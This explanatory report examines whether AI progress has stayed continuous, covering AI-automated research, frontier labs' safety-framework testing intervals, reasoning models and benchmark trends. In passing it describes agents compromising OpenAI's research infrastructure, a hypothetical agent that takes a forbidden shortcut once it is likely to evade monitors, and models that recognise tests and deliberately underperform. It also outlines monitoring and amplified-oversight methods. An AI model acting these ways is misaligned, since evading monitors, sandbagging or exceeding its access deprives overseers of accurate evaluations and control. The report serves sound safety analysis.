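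He also argued that behaviour can change abruptly even when abilities grow smoothly, because a strategy may become worthwhile only above a certain level of skill. Suppose an AI agent could take a forbidden shortcut that brings a gain of 1 if it succeeds and a loss of 9 if monitors catch it. An agent that maximises its expected result will take the shortcut only when its chance of success exceeds 90%. As that chance rises from 50% to 89%, testers never see the agent take the shortcut, but soon afterwards it starts to do so. Shah and colleagues' evidence is about what models can do, so it gives little reason to expect their behaviour to change gradually.

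Mowshowitz thought it reasonable for the company to plan mostly for continuous progress, provided it also had a plan in case progress suddenly stopped being continuous.

### How much AI research AI already does

By late 2026, the growth model's central assumption, that AI does the research, was partly true. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's November figures for research tasks that its agents completed without human help.

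| Estimated time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase could reflect its researchers making better choices about which tasks to give agents. Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

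OpenAI's researchers use the agents heavily. The median researcher's daily use in October would have cost $2,400 at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). However, long runtimes don't necessarily mean useful work, because an agent can spend hours on a bad idea. The researchers still criticised the agents' judgement. OpenAI sampled the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers credited those ideas to people. But they said that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for pretraining the later GPT-6.2 Astra.

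In *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, OpenAI wrote that its staff still set research priorities and judged which results to pursue, and that high-level planning made up a minimal share of what its agents produced. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expected computation and the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks.

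Anthropic reported a similar shift. According to The Rundown AI's description of Anthropic's index, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision, so the figure is not comparable with OpenAI's success rates.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that Anthropic's models were improving 1.9 times as fast as before on benchmarks of well-defined tasks (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the increase. METR did not run a controlled experiment, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential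 RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR observed no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. In the growth model, this means METR saw no sign that β was large enough to slow progress.

A small experiment by METR supports the same conclusion. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to make a fine-tuning script run faster. Participants with the newer model, Fable 5, took about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8×. This was a pilot with a single, clearly defined task, and research with vaguer goals may benefit less.

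Whether an acceleration fits approximate continuity depends more on its cause than on its size. Anthropic draws the same distinction in its safety policy. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and that the increase must plausibly come from automated research rather than growth in computation or other inputs. Cotra believes Anthropic has already crossed this threshold. If she is right about the cause, progress has departed from its trend over calendar time because one of the inputs grew, which is what Shah and colleagues expected.

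That is hard to verify, because nobody has a good measure of the input. Computation is measured in operations and data in tokens, but there is no agreed way to convert an agent's workday into a human researcher's. If forecasters infer the amount of automated research from how quickly models improve, every acceleration will look like a rise in research effort, and approximate continuity can never be shown to be false. To keep it testable, they would need to measure automated research separately, for example by running experiments like METR's pilot on a wider range of tasks.

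### Whether safety work can keep pace

Google DeepMind's answer to very fast progress is to use the same AI to speed up safety work. Shah and colleagues believe that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety. Progress that looks like a jump in calendar time would then be less abrupt relative to the amount of thought put into preparing for it. In the worked example, if a fixed share of the automated researchers worked on safety, safety research would also grow 256-fold in three years.

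This holds only if AI can take over safety work as completely as it takes over the rest. When part of a job cannot go faster, that part limits the whole, a relationship known as Amdahl's law. If people must do a fraction *h* of the work at their usual speed and AI does the remainder *k* times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

With *h* at 10% and *k* at 256, safety work would go only about 9.7 times faster. Research on abilities would face the same limit if it also needed people for a tenth of the work, so the danger is that safety work will need people for a larger share. This is plausible, because a developer can often check an improvement in ability with a benchmark, whereas people may have to judge whether a safety argument is sound. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has already become the bottleneck in ordinary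 programming at the company as Claude has written more code.

Shah and colleagues recognise the problem. They expect a period of elevated risk in which people have to make decisions quickly, and they emphasise methods that let people check AI's safety research efficiently. But people also need to be able to trust the AI that does this research. The MIRI author objects that nobody knows how to build a system that will reliably try to solve alignment, or whether a system able to solve it would already be able to cause a catastrophe. Mowshowitz says people once hoped to avoid asking AI to do this work, but he thinks developers have run out of practical alternatives.

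Contributions that OpenAI classified as safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area it tracked. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI linked the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. Even so, OpenAI wrote in its September report that "we cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace", and that more capable systems can be harder to monitor.

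A developer can also slow its AI development while it improves its safeguards. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened its controls. In August it restricted work on its Astra model further, and the computing power used for this work fell by 59% over the following week. But researchers moved to other models, which offset about 85% of the decline. The restrictions gave OpenAI time to secure Astra without greatly reducing the total computation used for reinforcement learning.

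## Testing intervals that assume gradual progress

A developer can slow down in time only if it notices early that a model is becoming dangerous. The three developers test for dangerous abilities under safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie required safeguards to the test results. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve developers that have since published such a framework.

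The first frameworks let a developer train a somewhat stronger model before testing again. That is reasonable only if a modest increase in inputs brings a modest increase in ability. The testing schedule therefore depended on this approximate continuity before Google DeepMind stated it as an assumption in 2025.

### The first rules

In its September policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. It promised to test for signs of the next level after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms), even partway through a training run. It would also test every three months to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools. Anthropic aimed for its tests to give warning when a model had only about a sixth of the effective compute at which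 it would become dangerous.

In its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which followed in December 2023, OpenAI promised to test as often as needed to catch any non-trivial change in ability, including whenever effective compute more than doubled or there was a "major algorithmic breakthrough". The framework gave no numerical margin and relied on forecasts instead. If OpenAI expected a model to reach "high" risk, it had to strengthen security by the time the model reached that level.

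In May 2024, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* set a goal of testing models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. The company wanted its tests to raise an alert before a model came within either of these intervals of a "critical capability level", the point at which the model might pose a heightened risk of severe harm without further safeguards.

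### How the margin works

Suppose a model would become dangerous at 120 units of effective compute. With a sixfold margin, Anthropic designs its test to give a warning at 20 units. It tests a model just below 20 and sees no warning. It extrapolates that the model would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous, so it continues training. It tests again after a fourfold increase, at just under 80 units. This time the test gives a warning, and the model would still need about 1.5 times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

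Anthropic made the margin larger than the testing interval so that it could keep training while it ran the tests, which can take a long time. Google DeepMind guaranteed a margin only as large as its interval. In the worst case, its second compute-based test would come just as the model reached the critical level, although the three-month rule would usually require a test before then.

How long an interval lasts depends on how fast effective compute grows. If it grows by a factor of *g* each year, an *m*-fold increase takes

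t = log m / log g years

At 11× a year, the rate implied by Google DeepMind's figures, effective compute grows fourfold in about seven months. If the exponential growth rate tripled, effective compute would grow 11³-fold in a year, and a fourfold increase would take about ten weeks. Google DeepMind's 2024 framework included a similar case among its critical levels, a model that could make algorithms improve three times as fast. If only algorithms sped up and computation kept growing at its old rate, the intervals would shrink by a little less than half.

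| Compute interval | At 11× a year | If algorithms improve three times as fast | If the whole growth rate triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× (OpenAI) | 15 weeks | 8 weeks | 5 weeks |
| 4× (Anthropic) | 30 weeks | 16 weeks | 10 weeks |
| 6× (Google DeepMind) | 39 weeks | 21 weeks | 13 weeks |

Faster growth also leaves less time to run tests. Anthropic's spare factor of 1.5 lasts about nine weeks at a growth rate of 11× a year, but only three weeks at the tripled rate.

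At ordinary rates of growth, Anthropic's three-month rule would have required a test before its fourfold rule did. The fourfold rule would come first only if effective compute grew more than 256-fold (4⁴) in a year. The fourfold rule mattered more within a single large training run. Suppose a run lasts 80 days at a steady pace and ends with 16 times the computation of the last model tested. It reaches four times that computation on day 20, so Anthropic would have to test then as well as at the end. But a partly trained model has not yet had its later fine-tuning and may look less capable than it will become, so Anthropic promised to do some fine-tuning for these tests too.

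### If ability jumps between tests

Now suppose ability jumps, and the model becomes dangerous at 60 units instead of 120. The test at 20 units finds no danger, and by the next test, at 80, the model has been dangerous for some time. In this case, Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to lock down access to the weights immediately, have senior staff decide whether to delete them, and then revise the policy, for example by testing more often. These steps could limit the harm, but the margin would already have failed.

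In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, Mowshowitz saw big advantages in OpenAI's approach but thought its biggest danger was that it could fail to anticipate "exactly the most dangerous situations where something discontinuous happens". Forecasts protect against such jumps no better than a fixed margin does, since they also extrapolate from what earlier models could do.

The record on single tasks is somewhat reassuring. Under any of the three intervals, at least one test would have fallen partway through the increases in computation behind the two largest jumps in ability that Shah and colleagues describe. That test would have helped only if the ability had begun to show by then.

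### What effective compute can miss

The rules also depend on measuring effective compute well. Anthropic defined it as roughly the computation a model would have needed without any improvements in pretraining or fine-tuning techniques. It planned to estimate this from how abilities scale, and gave the loss on a set of test data as an example. With the curve given earlier for loss and computation, the calculation runs backwards from a new model's loss L:

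effective compute = (a / (L − L₀))^(1/b)

Because *b* is small, a small error in the loss causes a large error in the estimate of effective compute. If *b* is 0.1, a fourfold increase in effective compute lowers the removable part of the loss, L − L₀, by only 13%. Overestimating that part by 5% would make the estimate of effective compute about 1.6 times too low, which is more than the 1.5-fold margin Anthropic had.

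A larger problem is that a model can become more capable without getting better at predicting text. A developer might teach a finished model to use a web browser, let it reason for an hour instead of a minute, or connect it to better software. The model could then improve sharply at long tasks while its loss on the test data stayed the same.

The developers knew this, and the three-month rules were one response. Anthropic also counted a model as dangerous if extra post-training with the best techniques known at the time could make it so for less than 1% of the cost of its original training. Google DeepMind similarly took into account any "reasonably foreseeable" fine-tuning and supporting software. OpenAI described a fictional case in which its staff discover a much better way of prompting a model. They then forecast that the next model will reach "critical" risk in cybersecurity within six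 months, and OpenAI stops training it until safeguards are in place.

These provisions work for techniques that testers know about or can foresee. If an outsider finds a new technique the day after a test, up to three months could pass before the next scheduled test.

The calendar rules also assume steady progress. Three months of fine-tuning research produces a predictable amount of progress only if researchers work at a predictable speed. If AI made that research three times as fast, each three-month interval would contain nine months of progress at the old rate. The calendar rules were meant to cover progress that the compute measure missed, but they would become less reliable as AI sped up research.

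### How the rules changed

In 2023 Anthropic thought more dangerous models might need tests after every twofold increase, or a larger margin to allow for progress in post-training. The first major revision of its policy, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), instead kept the fourfold figure and doubled the calendar interval to six months. A model that reached either limit counted as "notably more capable" than the last one fully tested and needed another full assessment. A model below both limits needed no further testing unless the official in charge of the policy asked for it.

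Anthropic said it measured fine-tuning progress in calendar time because it had no metric for the effect of these improvements. The lack of a metric is a reason to use calendar time, but not to lengthen the interval. With a six-month interval, the fourfold rule triggers a test before the six months are up if effective compute grows more than 16-fold a year, a rate well within the range that Ho now considers likely.

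The 2024 policy is also more explicit about what its assessments leave out. A full assessment is meant to determine whether a model is unlikely to reach a dangerous threshold "absent surprising advances in widely accessible post-training enhancements". Anthropic allowed for some improvement in the months after a test, but wrote that the effects were very difficult to estimate. The assessment was therefore not meant to rule out a model reaching the threshold if the advances were surprising enough.

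Google DeepMind dropped the sixfold and three-month figures in February 2025. Version 2.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) says instead that the company intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", along with any model that might show an exceptional increase in ability. The passage gives no reason for the change. It adds that the company may test more often, or set the alert earlier or later, if the pace of progress makes the margin inadequate. This helps if progress accelerates over several rounds of testing, but not if the first sign of acceleration is a model that has already passed the critical level.

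Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the twofold rule. OpenAI now tests every frontier model it plans to release, any agent that substantially extends what AI can do (even one that only its own staff will use), and any update with an unexpectedly large gain in ability. It tests a model during development only if its forecasts suggest that the model could cause severe harm before release. The change log lists twelve changes but does not mention dropping the rule.

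OpenAI said it needed faster tests because it was releasing better models more often, as advances in reasoning could "unlock new capabilities without as much training as the previous paradigm". It wanted automated tests that could keep up with the releases, with occasional deeper studies to check those tests. The same advances are a plausible reason for dropping the old rule, although OpenAI did not make that connection. A trigger based on training computation gives little warning if ability can rise without much training.

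Google DeepMind moved to a similar system in September 2025 with version 3.0 of its framework (*Frontier Safety Framework*, 2025). The company assesses a new model before its first external release. It assesses later versions if they have meaningful new abilities or perform materially better, because such changes may undermine the earlier case that the model is safe. To assess the danger that AI will speed up AI research, the company may supplement test scores with evidence of how much its own research has accelerated.

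Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, released in April 2026, describes how the company decides whether a gain is large enough. After a post-training run, the company looks at the model's size, origin and scores on general benchmarks, and may run a light version of the tests for dangerous abilities. When it runs the full tests, it tries to give the model suitable tools and enough computation for reasoning, so the framework now explicitly covers one of the gains that the old measure could miss. However, the company sets its alerts only "marginally earlier" than the critical levels. If a model triggers an alert but still seems far from the critical level, the company may move the alert.

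The third major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in February and is organised around Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an unofficial copy of the announcement, the reports are due every three to six months and explain how a model's abilities, the ways it could cause harm and the safeguards relate to each other. Version 3.4 of the policy (2026), dated July, still includes Risk Reports.

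The newer rules at OpenAI and Google DeepMind cover more kinds of progress than effective compute did, but they leave more to the companies' judgement, because people can disagree about whether a gain is "material" more easily than about whether an increase is fourfold. This loss of precision matters less to outsiders than it might, because they could seldom check the developers' own calculations of effective compute.

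Tying tests to releases creates another gap, because a developer can use a model internally for months before anyone outside sees it. The agents that compromised OpenAI's research infrastructure in 2026 were working inside the company. OpenAI's rule covers some internal agents, and Google DeepMind considers risky internal uses once a model passes certain thresholds, but neither company has replaced the old commitment to test at fixed points during training with an equally definite one.

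### Bowman's prediction

In *The Checklist*, Bowman expected fixed margins to stop working, but in 2024 he still saw a use for them. Without a margin, a company might train a model under moderate security and discover afterwards that the model needed much stronger protection. A margin that is too wide makes a company adopt expensive safeguards before it needs them. Bowman hoped that better forecasts would turn the choice of margin "from guesswork to reasonably confident science" and allow narrower margins in some cases.

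But he thought such margins would "likely become unsustainable" once AI could do much of the work of AI research. AI would then speed up progress in fine-tuning and in getting more out of existing models, so pretraining runs would no longer be the obvious time to test. He thought developers should then assess every nontrivial advance they learned of, whether from their own research, published work or the behaviour of users. Many would require new tests, which would have to be fast and largely automatic.

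OpenAI and Google DeepMind have moved in this direction. Both now respond to gains in ability and use automated tests to keep up with frequent new versions. OpenAI also watches for new techniques and treats any single test result as a lower bound on what a model can do. But OpenAI made the change before AI was doing much of its research, and it gave reasoning models as the cause. Both companies' rules are also looser than Bowman's, because each advance in a series could be nontrivial but fall short of a "material" gain.

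More frequent testing won't help if the results are wrong. Bowman expected models to become able to recognise a test and influence its outcome without writing down their reasoning. A model might then score low by deliberately underperforming, and the developer would base its safety margin on an underestimate of the model's ability. OpenAI's 2025 framework proposes finding ways to bring out the hidden ability or, if that fails, assuming a cautious upper bound for it.

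Some tests are also hard to speed up. OpenAI's deeper studies can include laboratory trials of whether a model helps people with biological work. OpenAI's threshold for critical self-improvement is met when AI sustains a pace of one new generation of models about every four weeks, a fifth of the time it took in 2024. At that pace, two more generations would appear before a two-month trial produced its results.

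## Reasoning models as a test of the assumption

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, its first models trained to reason at length before answering. Developers have not changed their methods as much since. Bowman published *The Checklist* that same month, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their 2025 plans when reasoning models were already on sale, so they could word their assumptions to fit them. The growth in AI abilities since those plans is therefore a fairer test of them than the release of o1.

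### What changed in 2024

Language models could already reason step by step if a user asked them to. OpenAI's addition was to train them on the results of that reasoning. The model tries the same problem several times, writes a chain of thought each time, and earns a reward if its final answer is right. In simplified form, training then changes the weights w by

Δw ∝ (R − R̄) ∇ log P

P is the probability the model gave to the text it wrote, and ∇ log P is the direction to move the weights to make that text more likely. R is the reward for this attempt, and R̄ is the average reward over all the attempts. If two of eight attempts succeed, R̄ is 0.25. Training then pushes the model towards each successful attempt with a strength of 0.75 and away from each failed one with a strength of 0.25. Habits that tend to produce right answers, such as checking a result or dropping a bad approach, become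 more common without anyone writing examples of them.

Developers can also let a model do more computation each time someone uses it. A model that writes 20,000 tokens before answering does roughly 100 times as much computation as one that writes 200. Reinforcement learning and long reasoning therefore gave developers two more uses for their chips besides pretraining.

Pachocki dates OpenAI's first convincing results with the method to mid-2023, in an internal project called RLSlow, more than a year before OpenAI released o1-preview to the public.

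### Whether this was a new paradigm

OpenAI called reasoning models a "new paradigm", while Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind placed them on the same spectrum as chatbots. The two companies agree about what these models are but use the word "paradigm" differently. OpenAI used it for a particular way of training and using a model, while Google DeepMind uses it for scaling up learning and search of any kind.

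Reasoning models fit easily within the broader definition. Reinforcement learning is a form of learning, and a chain of thought in which the model tries several approaches and keeps the best is a form of search. An ordinary chatbot does much less searching, so reasoning models are arguably closer than chatbots to Google DeepMind's example, the Go program.

If OpenAI's usage is right, a paradigm shift has already happened, and it was fairly mild. The same companies stayed ahead and kept using the same kinds of chips and networks. But the shift was large enough to undermine testing rules based on training computation. Google DeepMind's broad assumption still held afterward, though some narrower assumptions about today's models were out of date.

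### The trend before and after o1

The Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined index of benchmark scores, relies on item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for human tests. The chance that a model answers a question correctly is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. Fitting all three to a large table of results puts models on one scale, even if they took different tests. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

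Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to earlier models' results on this index and three other measures, then checked how well each curve predicted later models' results. Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The best fit across those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast.

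Epoch AI updated the two lines for its own index in September 2026.

| | Models without reasoning training | Reasoning models |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in the best score, points a year | 6 | 14 |
| Height of the line, September 2024 | 132.6 | 137.3 |
| Height of the line, June 2026 | 143.7, if extended | 162.0 |

The one-off jump was therefore about 4.7 points, or nine months of progress at the old rate. The change in slope had a larger effect. Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026. A forecaster who extended the old trend in September 2024 would not have expected that score until about the spring of 2029, nearly three years later.

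The break was also hard to see at first. o1-mini scored 136.6, which was within the 90% range for the next record on the old trend. The full o1 followed in December and scored 142.7, clearly above that range.

The best score has risen steadily since then. Thirteen reasoning models have set a new best score, and all were within 2.2 points of the line, or about two months of progress at the new rate. Ten of those records came after Google DeepMind published its plan. The largest increase among the ten was 3.2 points, from GPT-5.4 Pro to GPT-5.5 Pro. No model had beaten Fable 5 by the middle of August 2026, but a pause of that length was still within the 90% range. The data end there and don't include the newest models.

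The date and size of the acceleration are less certain than the table suggests. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found that growth in the index sped up by 90% in April 2024, five months before o1-preview was released. In the April 2026 study, curves that keep getting steeper also predicted the individual measures well, so progress could still be accelerating.

The fourth measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, though Epoch AI had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. WeirdML tests whether a model can write working machine learning code in five attempts without outside tools. The other three measures lean towards mathematics and programming, where software can check answers and reinforcement learning works best. Epoch AI warned that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much.

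### How long a task AI can finish

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human expert, that the model would complete half the time. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

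In March 2025 METR estimated that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, or growing 3.3× a year. It has grown faster since 2024, perhaps tenfold a year on the longer set of tasks that METR adopted in 2026. Estimates of the speed-up vary with the tasks and the starting date. The earlier Epoch AI analysis found a 40% speed-up beginning in October 2024, while the later study found a two- to threefold increase.

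This measure has become much less useful for testing continuity. When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that readings above 16 hours were unreliable because the test tasks were too easy. A sudden jump from 20 hours to 200 would now be hard to distinguish from ordinary progress. METR's tasks also have clearer instructions than most paid work and are scored automatically, and agents do worse on messier tasks.

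### Whether the inputs rose as well

Faster progress breaks Google DeepMind's assumption only if computation, data and research effort didn't speed up to match.

Training computation alone does not explain the acceleration. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher on the index five months later. At the old rate, that gain would have taken almost two years.

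Effective compute can be made to fit, but only with a very large increase. Google DeepMind's figures implied growth of about 11× a year. The two slopes, before rounding, are 14.2 and 6.4 points a year. If each multiplication of effective compute still brought the same number of points, effective compute would have to grow by

11^(14.2/6.4) ≈ 200× a year

That is within the 10× to 250× range implied by Anson Ho's recent guess about the speed of software progress. But researchers estimate software progress largely from how fast models improve, so this agreement is nearly circular.

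A better explanation may be that developers shifted computation to reinforcement learning, which had previously received little. Suppose reinforcement learning took 1% of the training budget in 2024 and 50% in 2026, while the whole budget grew 5× a year. Computation for reinforcement learning would then have grown 1,250-fold in two years, or about 35× a year. Abilities that depend on it could have improved very quickly without a jump relative to the computation used. This growth would have to slow soon, since a developer that already devotes half its budget to reinforcement learning can at most double that share.

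Those percentages are invented, because the developers do not publish the real ones. They also seldom disclose how much computation a model used to get its benchmark scores. Research effort has clearly risen, but the companies release only occasional figures. For example, Fortune (2026) reported that in mid-August the number of experiments per OpenAI researcher was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. Without consistent data over time for each input, nobody outside the companies can tell whether ability per unit of input changed smoothly in 2024 or jumped.

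### Anthropic's Mythos models

Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, looked like the clearest jump since o1. Anthropic examined it with its own version of the index, built from about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic divided the slope of its recent progress by the slope of its earlier progress and got a ratio between 1.86 and 4.3, depending on where it placed the break between the two periods. The error bars were wide, partly because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model well.

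In its assessment of Opus 4.7 later that month, Anthropic put Mythos Preview about 5.8 points above its previous trend of 13.6 points a year, a lead of about five months. Epoch AI found a somewhat larger lead in cybersecurity, where the model was seven months ahead of trend on an index of about fifteen benchmarks that mostly test whether AI can build working attacks.

Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, done without much help from the weaker models available at the time. It did not think that AI had caused the acceleration by automating its research. It withheld the details from the public but gave outside reviewers more information. Staff claims that Mythos Preview had made major discoveries on its own proved overstated when the company investigated them.

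Anthropic's staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but the company estimated that this sped up overall progress less than twofold, because experiments also need computation. Doubling the rate of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger. If progress grows as a power of researchers' productivity, the exponent on these figures is about 0.19, and a fourfold uplift would make progress about 1.3 times as fast.

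This makes Mythos Preview the best candidate for the kind of surprise that should be rare under approximate continuity. If Anthropic is right, a human idea raised general ability by several months' worth of progress at once. But a larger training run may also have contributed, and the company has not published enough to show how much each contributed.

The next models did not rise further above the old trend. Mythos 5, released in June, scored 161.3 on Anthropic's index (95% interval 157.3 to 165.4). Anthropic had reasoned that if AI-driven gains were compounding, Mythos 5 would be further above the trend than Mythos Preview. It was above by about the same amount, as if the trend line had moved up without getting steeper. METR (2026) also called Mythos 5 roughly on trend in its June summary, though it could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities even with 38 of its hardest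 software tasks.

Opus 5 followed in July with a score of 162.1. It was the first model in the cheaper Opus line to score above the trend. Anthropic saw no further acceleration but called the picture "not conclusive". The intervals for Mythos 5 and Opus 5 overlap so much that one could not tell a modest acceleration from none.

The jump was smaller for the industry as a whole. Fable 5, which is Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, scores almost exactly on the line in the public index. Over the previous half-year, Epoch AI had scored Anthropic's leading Claude models about two to four points below that line, while OpenAI set the records. Part of Anthropic's sudden progress was therefore catching up, at least on public benchmarks. A company that checks continuity only against its own earlier models may see a jump where the industry as a whole had none, or miss one that the industry did make.

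### A doubling on freelance work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded 2.5% of the time. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) presented a model that succeeded 41.3% of the time.

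Much of that rise came between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%, GPT-6 Astra 20.8% and Opus 5.5 21.3%. The odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold over the whole period and 3.2-fold between the two Fable versions. If the odds had grown at a constant rate, the rise between the two versions would have taken a little over four months. It took about ten weeks, which is about twice as fast as the year's average. However, the odds had been rising steeply since well before Fable 5.2.

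The lead over Opus 5.5 was much smaller on most other tests.

| Benchmark | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index (freelance projects) | 41.3% | 21.3% |
| RoboDojo Sim (simulated robotics) | 64.9% | 39.4% |
| Terminal-Bench-Science (research tasks) | 74.6% | 58.7% |
| FrontierSWE v2 (software engineering) | 69.9% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 74.2% | 67.7% |
| FrontierCode 2.0 (programming) | 49.1% | 45.5% |
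| OSWorld 2.1 (operating a computer) | 89.3% | 87.2% |

On another test of knowledge work, AA-Briefcase, Fable 5.2 met more of the marking criteria, but Opus 5.5 had a slightly higher Elo rating.

The scoring may explain some of the difference. A freelance project counts only if the whole result is good enough, so a modest gain in reliability can double the score. If each project had ten independent parts, raising the success rate on each part from 86% to 92% would raise the share of finished projects from about 22% to 43%. The doubling still matters to anyone who wants finished work or worries about what an unsupervised agent could accomplish.

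METR (2026) tested Mythos 5.2, the same underlying model, before release and judged it "a substantial step above Fable 5.1" on tasks whose results are easy to verify. Outsiders can't tell what produced the improvement. Anthropic cut its prices by a fifth from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2, so there is no sign of a much larger and costlier model, but prices are weak evidence of how much computation went into training.

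### How well continuity has held

Shah and colleagues said they could accept sudden improvements that were not too large, too frequent or too general.

No public result since 2024 shows a broad jump from failing at a kind of task to doing it reliably, which is what they would count as too large. The full o1 scored six points higher than o1-mini, a gain that would have taken about a year at the old rate, but earlier models could already do much of the same work less well. Fable 5.2 doubled the previous best score on freelance projects but still failed at more than half of them.

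The frequency of surprises is harder to judge because the plan gives no number. On a generous count, there have been three in 26 months: the first reasoning models, Mythos Preview and Fable 5.2. Two came from one company within seven months. Developers were able to test and release models throughout, so the pace has been workable, but a surprise every six months for another few years would cast doubt on the claim that they are rare.

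Generality is the weakest of the three. Reasoning training helped most in mathematics and programming, and Pachocki says that current algorithms still improve easily measured abilities faster than others. But the training also raised the general index, and mathematics and programming matter a great deal for cyberattacks and AI research. So a gain limited to a small part of human work can still include the abilities that Google DeepMind worries about most.

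The size of these jumps also depends on the scale used to measure them. The essay *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where 15 points near the top may not represent the same increase in intelligence as 15 points near the bottom. Progress that looks like a straight line on one reasonable scale could therefore look like a curve on another.

Approximate continuity has held up fairly well overall. Abilities rose in many modest steps, and the one clear break was mainly a shift to a faster rate of progress rather than a sudden jump. Developers' reliance on continuity to foresee dangers has held up less well, because past trends can give poor warning when a new method arrives, even if progress stays roughly continuous. Google DeepMind wants to anticipate dangers by extending current trends, but within two years of o1, abilities were almost three years ahead of the pre-2024 trend.

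Pachocki expects the next few years to bring "further capability jumps of equal or larger magnitude" than those of the past three, if development continues on its current path. Jumps of equal size would not require a discontinuity. From GPT-4 in March 2023 to Fable 5 in June 2026, the best score on the public index rose by 36 points. At 14 points a year, it would rise another 36 in about two and a half years with no further acceleration. Pachocki also expects AI to do a growing share of its own development, which could speed up the rise again. He writes that the results of large training runs still sometimes surprise OpenAI.

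## Safety methods that depend on the current paradigm, and risks set aside because of it

Surprising results from a training run are less dangerous if the developer's safety methods still work on the resulting model. Google DeepMind's broad assumption that advanced AI will come from today's methods has held since 2025, but most safety methods depend on narrower assumptions, such as that the model reasons in words or that developers can rewind its training.

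### From learning and search to a signal of good behaviour

Shah and colleagues base much of their plan for addressing misalignment on the current paradigm's use of learning and search. A system that learns or searches tries out actions and favours those that score well, so the developer needs an accurate way to score them.

People can give the score themselves as long as they understand the work. Shah and colleagues give the example of someone judging a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, without knowing why the program chose it. Their answer is amplified oversight, which aims for a judgement as good as a person could give after understanding all the AI's reasons and reflecting on them without limit. For example, two copies of a model could criticise each other's work in front of a human judge. If one copy hides a flaw in a program, the other has a reason to find and explain it. The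 judge then has a smaller question to answer, such as whether a line of code does what the critic claims.

This works only if hard questions break down into questions that people can answer well. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may be biased even on simple questions, and suggest modelling the bias and correcting for it. They expect overseers to keep up with AI moderately more capable than themselves, but not necessarily with superintelligence.

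Even an accurate signal covers only the situations that come up in training, and each judgement takes a lot of resources. In robust training, developers address the gaps in coverage by searching for inputs that make the model behave badly and training it on those. Monitoring reduces the resources needed by using a less demanding system to check everything the model does and pass the most suspicious cases to a better one.

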